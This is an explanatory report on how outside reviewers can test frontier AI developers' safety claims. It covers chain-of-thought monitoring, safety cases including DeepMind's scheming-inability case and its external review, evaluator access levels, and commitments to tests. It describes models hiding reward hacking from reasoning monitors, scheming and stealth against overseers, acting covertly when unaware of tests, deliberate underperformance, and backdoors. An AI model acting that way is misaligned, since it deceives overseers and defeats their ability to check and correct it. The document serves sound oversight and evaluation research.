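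This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is misleading. The explanation is well supported, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues also report that penalizing models for evading oversight can produce outputs that evade monitoring instead of the intended behavior.

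Google could detect the problem because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning and knew what the penalty had covered. An outside reviewer would likewise need the solutions, a way to identify shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, and a record of which parts of the model's output each reward or penalty was based on. A developer's promise never to penalize reasoning is less useful than such a record, because a developer can break the promise by accident, as Google's experience shows.

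A reviewer can also test how much control a model has over its written reasoning. The more control it has, the less a reviewer should rely on reasoning that looks innocent. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures such control, did not exist yet. Such a test can show that a model can leave things out of its reasoning, but not whether it did so in a particular case or whether its training encouraged it to. No test can yet reliably determine from the finished model whether training encouraged this.

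## How can the step from test results to "safe enough" be opened to attack?

Even a valid test result is not enough to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI relied on assumptions about what holds attackers back and how much skill is dangerous when it concluded from four biology scores that it need not treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Developers often scatter such assumptions through a long report or leave them out, which makes them hard for a reviewer to dispute. In a safety case, the developer sets out each step from the evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

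### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, car manufacturing and health care later adopted them, and British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. They suit regulation in which the authorities set a goal and the company must show how it meets it. In Britain the goal is usually to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing the risk when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

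AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI researchers borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases cover a finished model at release. The three researchers point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. A comparable case for an AI model would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to leave material about weapons out of the training data.

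This criticism is fair, but the comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can explain why a wing holds, whereas AI developers know much less about why a model behaves as it does. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests, and the reasoning from test results to conclusion needs more scrutiny.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". *Evidence* is a record of something observed, such as a test report. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. A *side claim* states a condition that the argument depends on. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe because the developer has dealt with each of five dangers, the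 argument depends on the side claim that there are no other dangers.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version of this method, in which each step is deductive wherever possible. In a deductive step, if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. When a step is only suggestive, nobody can say exactly what is missing from it. To make it deductive, the author has to write the missing part down as a side claim, which then needs its own evidence.

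They also want evidence to distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

A value of 1 means the evidence could appear only if the claim were true, 0 means it has no bearing on the claim, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. Suppose a model without a dangerous skill fails a test 95% of the time, but a model with the skill also fails 60% of the time because the tester put little effort into elicitation. As evidence that a model lacks the skill, a failure then scores only 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. If better elicitation cuts the skilled model's failure rate to 5%, the same result scores 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise judging these probabilities as low, medium or high, since exact figures are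 hard to defend.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn a step if it were true. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the tester having used an old version of the system, leaves the claim unsupported, though the claim may still be true. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is finished when its authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave small doubts, but only ones they have examined and consciously accepted.

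### A small case and three attacks on it

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its online service, and makes this inability argument:

- **Top claim:** The model cannot enable a person without hacking skills to break into a well-defended company network.
  - **Claim A:** Such a person could get in only if the model could carry out the whole attack by itself.
    - *Evidence:* interviews with security specialists.
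  - **Claim B:** The model cannot carry out such an attack by itself.
    - *Evidence:* it failed all 60 attempts on ten simulated networks.
    - *Side claim:* the simulated networks are no harder to break into than real ones.

If A and B are both true, the top claim follows. A reviewer now raises three defeaters.

| Defeater | Developer's response | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have failed because its tools kept breaking. | Logs show that the tools worked in all 60 attempts, and a stronger model broke into seven of the ten networks with the same scaffold. | Evidence answers the doubt, and the claim stands. |
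| An attacker could train the model further on hacking data. | The developer has not tested this, but customers of its service cannot retrain the model. | The top claim narrows to the model as offered through the service. It no longer applies if someone steals the weights. |
| A person might need only part of the attack from the model. In an outside trial, two of ten novices got in after the model wrote a message that tricked an employee into revealing a password. | None. | Claim A and the top claim are false. |

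More attempts on the simulated networks could not fix this case, because the third defeater applies even if their results are correct. The developer might still be able to release the model, but it would need a different argument, such as that its safeguards block this kind of help.

Some engineers measure confidence in a case by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which "2|3" means that a case has three defeaters and its writers have resolved two. The case above would score 2|3 even though its top claim is false. The developer could raise the score to 12|13 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why the case's writers dismissed it. If the recorded reason is that the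 tools worked in all 60 attempts, a reviewer can ask to see the logs.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

The fullest public test of a safety case for a leading AI model concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that this model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outsiders examined the case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026.

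DeepMind's argument has two branches. One is about what a misaligned model, meaning one with such unintended goals, would need in order to cause severe harm. DeepMind says that it would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act against overseers without their noticing, and DeepMind puts the required level at that of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means knowing relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as how people monitor the model, and being able to use them. Here DeepMind thinks a basic level would be enough. In the other branch, DeepMind argues from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. In short:

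1. Severe harm requires stealth AND awareness.
2. The model lacks stealth OR lacks awareness.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, so a reviewer has to attack one of the premises. The second premise contains an "or", so it holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. If DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacked stealth and 80% sure that it lacked awareness, and the two judgments were independent, it could be 96% sure that the model lacked at least one. But both judgments rest on the same kind of test, and a model that deliberately underperformed could fail the tests for both, so the judgments are not independent and the figure would be lower.

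DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In nine of the awareness tests, the model has to work out that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the two most informative stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

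### What the reviewers found

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports.

The reviewers' first difficulty was working out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the text discusses only scheming. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain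 Android and Search. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be harsher than DeepMind intended.

DeepMind also provided no *system model*, a description of the assured system's components. A model used inside a company usually runs with a scaffold, memory, tools and monitors. The reviewers drew up a system model with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself. The other ten matter because they can supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, a model does not have to work out how people monitor it if its instructions include that information. A scaffold can also split a harmful plan into many steps that each look innocent.

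The most important gap concerns human oversight. To show that a model would need exceptional stealth, DeepMind relied on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph saying that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill. Even if the premise is true of people, the inference holds only if companies supervise AI as closely as they supervise people and the two are alike in relevant ways. One relevant difference is that an AI may write code much faster than anyone can read it.

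DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 doubts, or "defeaters", on the reviewers' list. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the broader claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. One of their objections would defeat almost any inability argument. For systems that can cause severe harm, they write, engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this by testing alone. By the rule of three, demonstrating so low a probability would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. DeepMind could not have met this objection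 by running its tests better, because the objection is to relying only on tests.

### How far do the counter-examples reach?

The reviewers attacked the premise about oversight by looking for people who had caused great harm under ordinary supervision without being especially stealthy. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

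The CrowdStrike case alone refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. CrowdStrike's employees worked under the company's normal controls, hid nothing, and caused harm above the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, so its case doesn't count as severe harm by the reviewers' definition, but it does show how fast one bad change can do damage.

Both incidents were accidents, however, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. If a destructive change can get through review by mistake, a saboteur could submit the same change and call it a mistake, which would take little stealth. But companies make huge numbers of changes and very few cause disasters, so the saboteur would have to know which change would get through and do great damage. That knowledge is close to what DeepMind means by situational awareness. The two incidents are therefore strong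 evidence against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, but almost no evidence against the claim that it requires situational awareness.

A third example, which the reviewers mention briefly, may be more relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros because of a trader who had hidden his positions from his supervisors. He deceived them on purpose, as a scheming model would. DeepMind could reply that anyone who deceives supervisors for long has the exceptional stealth that its argument requires.

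If severe harm requires only awareness, and not stealth as well, then evidence that the model lacks stealth no longer supports the case. The case would depend entirely on the eleven awareness tests, nine of which are variations on a single task. These examples show that DeepMind has not ruled out a disaster in the way it said it had, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause one.

### What worked in the review

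The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving the model has the right goals. They called the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing them, and found the case more open about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a leading model. They regarded its gaps as typical of the field. DeepMind's openness let the reviewers find the weak premise about oversight, which DeepMind had drawn as a separate box with its supposed evidence underneath.

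Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence by asking how probable each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found the exercise useful for thinking but reported that its outputs were "not directly useful", because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The first, unstructured reading was surprisingly productive. The reviewers' combined notes from it already contained many of the concerns that they later developed in detail, and a few that the structured work never took up, such as the point that DeepMind treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks.

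The reviewers had just studied Assurance 2.0 when they wrote those notes, so the method may have helped even then. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, helped invent the method, which is a reason to be cautious about their favorable verdict on it. Several of their findings, such as the missing side claims, are partly complaints that DeepMind did not follow the notation closely enough. The findings about oversight and undefined terms do not depend on any notation.

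### Reworking the case for a customer

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's case. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its code. Bloomfield and one other team member had worked on the April review.

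They found that RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's conclusion, because DeepMind had assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They therefore argue that DeepMind's case is really a *control argument*, which holds that people and safeguards would stop a model from doing harm, and not an inability argument. DeepMind's definition of harm did not suit RobotCorp either, because a billion-dollar threshold is of little use to a company that considers a single death or a loss of $10 million unacceptable.

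The team then withdrew the premise that oversight would work as well on AI as on people. DeepMind had attached no quantity to it, so no measurement could count against it, and "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The team did not claim to have disproved the premise. They replaced it with a claim that the company's checks catch at least a stated share of harmful code changes before anyone adds them to the product. RobotCorp could test this by planting harmful changes and counting how many its checks catch. If they caught 150 out of 200, a claim to catch 90% would be false. The team also specified the opponent, an agent that codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes, but cannot alter the software that checks them.

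The new top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allotted half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming. One of the 18 defeaters in their own table is that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything. They marked the inability branch for removal and have not yet gathered any evidence for the new controls. They therefore changed the decision the case was meant to support from whether RobotCorp should use the agent to whether it should pay for further work on the controls.

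The exercise shows how an attack on one premise can lead to a claim that a reviewer could test, but it can't show that the new case would succeed, because RobotCorp is fictional. The team expects inability arguments to stop working soon for the most capable models. This has already begun in some fields, since OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and relies on safeguards there.

### How sure can anyone be of the whole case?

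A case with many steps can be weak even if every step looks strong. If all the claims must be true, they are independent, and every step is deductive, the confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. If some steps are only suggestive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding up the doubts instead (the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it), which gives a cautious lower limit on confidence in the top claim. For claims that aren't independent, they recommend a statistical model of how the claims depend on each other. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an inability argument about hacking. To be 95% sure of that part's conclusion, one would have to be 99.3% sure of each of its seven components.

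| Confidence in each of seven components | Product, if independent | After adding up the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Few people could honestly claim to be 99.3% sure of a statement such as "attackers would need this skill". A complete case has many more than seven components, so each would need to be even more certain. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can help, as with the two missing abilities in DeepMind's case, but only if they don't share a weakness.

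The numbers are also hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the examples each method's inventors had used. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried having several language models play a panel of experts who estimate each probability, partly because others could repeat the procedure. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, and these estimates concern future events for which there is little data. Barrett, Fox and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of the exercise is that it improves the case by making people ask which doubts matter most.

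Knowing which step the developer considers weakest is probably more useful to a reviewer than a single confidence percentage for the whole case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers to identify at least this step. They did not calculate their own confidence in the case because it still had unresolved defeaters.

### Cases written to persuade

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they are prone to *confirmation bias*. Their writers set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook the rest.

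The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in midair over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the broader causes of the loss, called "lamentable". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the case had "missed obvious risks" and produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it plainly was not. The faults he listed included prior assumptions of safety, obscure language and audits that looked only at process. He called the result "paper safety". He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the British defense ministry reviewed and rejected the idea.

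Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines whether regulators should rely on them. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarized her concern that a regulator who reads a safety case may adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it instead of acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. One possible answer is that they check designs against detailed standards. No such standards exist for the most capable AI models, so a reviewer depends more on the developer's account of what could go wrong.

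Supporters of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. AI safety cases are often written around the time of release, so the objection about timing may apply to them too.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence because writing a safety case harms their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right, since a team that must list its defeaters from the start has more reason to look for bad news than one that writes its argument after deciding to release.

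Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer to confirmation bias is to search for defeaters at every stage of the work. They also propose *counter-cases*, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. This team has an easier job than the people who wrote the original case, because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated counter-cases in practice in 2020, but the DeepMind review provides some evidence that they are useful. One of its three counter-cases is about questions that DeepMind's tests did not cover, such as whether a model used inside the company could tamper with the software that tests it.

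Independent review is the other common answer, but having an independent adviser was evidently not enough for the Nimrod. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the defense ministry drew up its safety case, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The reviewers of DeepMind's case tried to avoid this failure by following Leveson's advice to set out to show that the system is *not* safe. They also wrote down their doubts separately before discussing them, so that they would not simply adopt DeepMind's view or each other's.

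AI adds to the problem of paper safety. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a company can now use AI to produce a coherent safety case that nobody there understands. They propose testing the decision-maker, for instance by planting an error in the case and seeing whether that person finds it. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

Timing limits what an outside reviewer can achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby note that external reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. The review of DeepMind's case came even later, about eleven months after DeepMind published it, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had long been in use.

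## How can a reviewer check what cannot be published?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents, but much of the evidence behind safety claims is too sensitive to publish. Test records may describe specific pathogens or contain prompts that defeat a safeguard. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Competitors could copy how a developer chooses and cleans its training data. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

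Some secrecy protects only the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists reputational damage among the risks to a developer if a reviewer finds worrying behavior and the public hears of it. A reader who sees only a redaction can't tell whether it hides dangerous instructions or something that would embarrass the company.

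*Structured access* is a compromise between publishing the evidence and withholding it. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets a reviewer use it through a controlled interface, which can give more access than customers get. Charnock and colleagues trace the idea to work by Shevlane in 2022 and by Bucknall and Trager in 2023. Developers can add controls that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, logs of everything a reviewer does, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not take copies.

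### Access to the model

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, a reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers. The developer may also provide the model's raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints and versions without safeguards. *Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and lets the reviewer fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. *White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including its activations.

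**Versions without safeguards.** To test the claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a reviewer needs a helpful-only version, so that refusals don't hide the skill. They also need to be able to switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers.

**Token probabilities.** Suppose a developer claims that its model answers a certain prompt with a certain dangerous sentence less than once in a million times. A reviewer who can only send prompts would need about three million answers without that sentence to support the claim, by the rule of three. A reviewer who can see token probabilities can instead multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which takes one pass through the model. If the sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.2 after the tokens before it, the probability of the whole sentence is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But this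 result applies only to that exact wording, and the model could phrase the same content in many other ways.

Token probabilities also make ordinary scores more precise. If a model has a 60% chance of picking the right option, the token probability gives that 60% directly, while a single answer shows only whether the model was right that time. A reviewer can therefore get a precise score from fewer answers, and Charnock and colleagues suggest this could partly make up for a short review.

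A reviewer needs **activations and editable reasoning** to test the claim that a model behaved well for reasons other than recognizing the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an evaluation group that studies deception by AI models, cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time, while its activations showed unspoken awareness of one 6.5% of the time. If the activation readings are right, a reviewer who saw only the reasoning would have missed nearly nine cases in ten. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time with a newer technique that translates activations into text. The two analyses may not cover the same tests, but the difference is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

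To find out whether this awareness changes behavior, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Without the speculation, the rate was about 24% in both experiments. Nobody could run these experiments through an ordinary interface, because they require changing the model's reasoning partway through and letting the model continue.

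**Fine-tuning.** In the hacking example in the previous section, the developer had not tested whether an attacker could train the model further on hacking data. A reviewer with fine-tuning access could run that test. The result matters most if customers can retrain the model or if the developer publishes the weights. Fine-tuning access also helps a reviewer assess a model that deliberately underperforms, since training may bring out a skill that prompts do not.

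### Information and time

Questioning the model cannot settle claims about what the developer did, such as a claim that it removed material on weapons from the training data. To test that claim, a reviewer needs at least a list of the excluded topics and an estimate of how much got past the filters, and ideally a way to search the data. It also helps to see the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Without them, a reviewer may not know whether the model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because the developer had instructed it not to answer.

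A developer can share its internal test results in more or less detail. OpenAI once assured METR, without sharing the results, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such an assurance is better than none, since a company takes a risk by signing a false statement, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. A description of the methods would let a reviewer look for weaknesses in the tests. With full transcripts, the reviewer could regrade the answers and find errors like the rejected dollar signs in Singh's math test.

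Time limits what a reviewer can check. In a few days, a reviewer can't test a claim that a model fails even with a scaffold built for the task, because the reviewer has to build the scaffold. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and so tend to find only obvious problems. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by the policy think tank IAPS on models that recognize tests, also concludes that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous work.

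A longer review can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the reviewer works, so that the tested version differs from the released one. A reviewer who waits for the final version avoids this mismatch but misses earlier dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. A reviewer who arrives only for the last week before release can't test a claim that the model was safe during that internal use.

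More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. For example, a model may have a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. According to Charnock and colleagues, even someone who has read a full description of the training data may find a backdoor very hard to detect by sending prompts.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but it doesn't list what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap:

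| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| **Model** | Prompts, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safeguards | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, classifier responses | All activations, custom training methods, direct access to classifiers |
| **Information** | Topics in the training data, system instructions, summary of internal results, performance of safeguards | Detailed test methods, tool and sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, scaffold design |
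| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the results |

The time limit comes from the Code, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The researchers matched levels to standards using their own reading of the Code, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation. They also warn that meeting one of the standards isn't necessarily enough to comply.

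The lowest level, AL1, requires more than some developers have provided. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of the required time, so "best practice" here is closer to what the Code requires than to what companies do. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

People also disagree about what counts as the state of the art. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues placed full access to activations beyond the state of the art, because no outside evaluator had tried it on a model with private weights. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that access to activations should be part of the state of the art for testing whether a model might escape human control. It pointed out that the Code already counts activations, where appropriate, as adequate access for a developer's own evaluators, and asked that outsiders get whatever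 access the internal team had. Apollo Research has an interest in this rule, which would make its work easier. But the rule has a sound basis, because a reviewer without activations can't fully check a claim that the developer needed them to support.

### Is it enough to query the model?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, summarize the argument that a tester can't cover the enormous number of possible prompts and that the results depend on which elicitation techniques the tester uses. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

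If a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible triggers. A tester who tried a million a day would need more than 340,000 years to try them all. A reviewer with white-box access can search in other ways, such as by using gradients to look for inputs that lead toward harmful behavior. Gradients measure how small changes to the input or the model would change the output. Using them improves the reviewer's chance of finding the trigger but doesn't guarantee success.

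Deeper access to a model gives a dishonest or careless reviewer more to leak. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, and activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A reviewer who works for several developers could also carry trade secrets between them without meaning to. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers only partly reduces these risks, because anyone who receives token probabilities through an interface can still analyze them.

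Deeper access is not always more dangerous, however. Perhaps the most direct way for a malicious reviewer to do harm is to ask a helpful-only version of a model, which refuses nothing, for help with a cyberattack. That requires only black-box access, and developers already give some evaluators helpful-only versions. A developer that trusts a reviewer with one has a weaker case for withholding token probabilities to prevent misuse, though it may still have trade secrets to protect.

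Most evidence for the benefits of white-box testing comes from models with public weights, and the security risks are mostly predicted rather than observed. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could clearly provide AL2 access today with ordinary legal and technical protections. The access a reviewer needs also depends on the claim. Prompting a model may be enough to show that it can write working attack code, but it is rarely enough to show that the model can't.

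### From access to assurance

As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, a developer that announces it gave evaluators access has not told the public what they tested or found.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing by other methods. For the claim that GPT-6 Astra falls short on laboratory troubleshooting, a reviewer could confirm the ProtocolQA score by regrading Astra's answers to the 108 questions. This requires only records and could take a few days. Alternatively, the reviewer could give novices the helpful-only model and watch them try to repair a harmless procedure in a real laboratory. This trial could show that ProtocolQA is a poor measure of how well the model helps with troubleshooting in practice, but it would take months and require much more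 trust between the developer and the reviewer.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building a review around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This is sensible because the claim determines what access the reviewer needs. Leaders of several developers promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that OpenAI's first agreements fall short. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to be transparent about the nature of their access as well as their findings. A finding of no problems means little to readers who don't know where the reviewer could look.

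Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much they can conclude from an audit. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, they see more unpublished information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole. At higher levels, auditors make fewer assumptions and cover all relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they check continuously and can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

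Access levels and assurance levels measure different things. A reviewer with AL3 access to one model could still fall short of AAL-2, because even someone who knew everything about the model wouldn't know whether the company monitors how its own staff use it. An audit can also go out of date within days, as the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold.

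AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. One obstacle is that a reviewer can question staff and read records but can't easily tell whether the records are genuine, or whether the model behind the interface is the one customers use. Cryptography and secure hardware can partly solve these problems.

### Committing to a test in advance

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. A developer can use a hash to prove that it finalized a test in advance, without publishing the test.

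1. The developer puts the questions, the grading rules and the danger threshold in one file.
2. It adds a *salt*, which is a long random number, and computes the hash H(test set, salt).
3. It publishes the hash on a dated public record, then runs the test.
4. Later, it reveals the file and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

If the developer had raised the threshold from 54% to 60% after seeing the score, the hashes would not match. The salt prevents guessing. If the developer committed only to a threshold in whole percentage points and used no salt, a competitor could hash all 101 possibilities from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit salt, the competitor would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for each threshold.

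The developer can show the file to one reviewer under a duty of secrecy instead of publishing it. The reviewer then confirms that the file matches the public hash, and the questions stay out of the next model's training data.

A *Merkle tree* lets the developer reveal part of a test. The developer hashes each question with its own salt, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It publishes only this final hash. To prove that a question was among 1,024 in the test, it needs to reveal the question, its salt and ten other hashes, one for each level of the tree. A reviewer could pick 20 questions at random and inspect them while the other 1,004 stayed secret.

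A commitment proves that the file existed on the day the developer published the hash and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that anyone ran the test or that the developer reported the score honestly, and it doesn't prevent selective reporting. A developer could commit to twenty tests, run them all and open only the commitment for the test with the most reassuring result. To prevent this, the developer has to list its commitments in one public place and agree to open every one, at least to a reviewer.

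### Hardware that reports which code it ran

A developer can also publish a hash of a model's weights. But a reviewer who uses the model through an interface doesn't have the weights, so they can't recompute the hash.

Secure hardware offers one solution. As a computer starts up, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of software before it runs. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key, and a reviewer compares them with the hashes of software they have already inspected. Engineers call this *remote attestation*, which is different from a reviewer's attestation, a statement made by a person. The check can also control access to secrets. For example, a separate server can hold the key to the encrypted weights and release it only to a computer whose hashes match.

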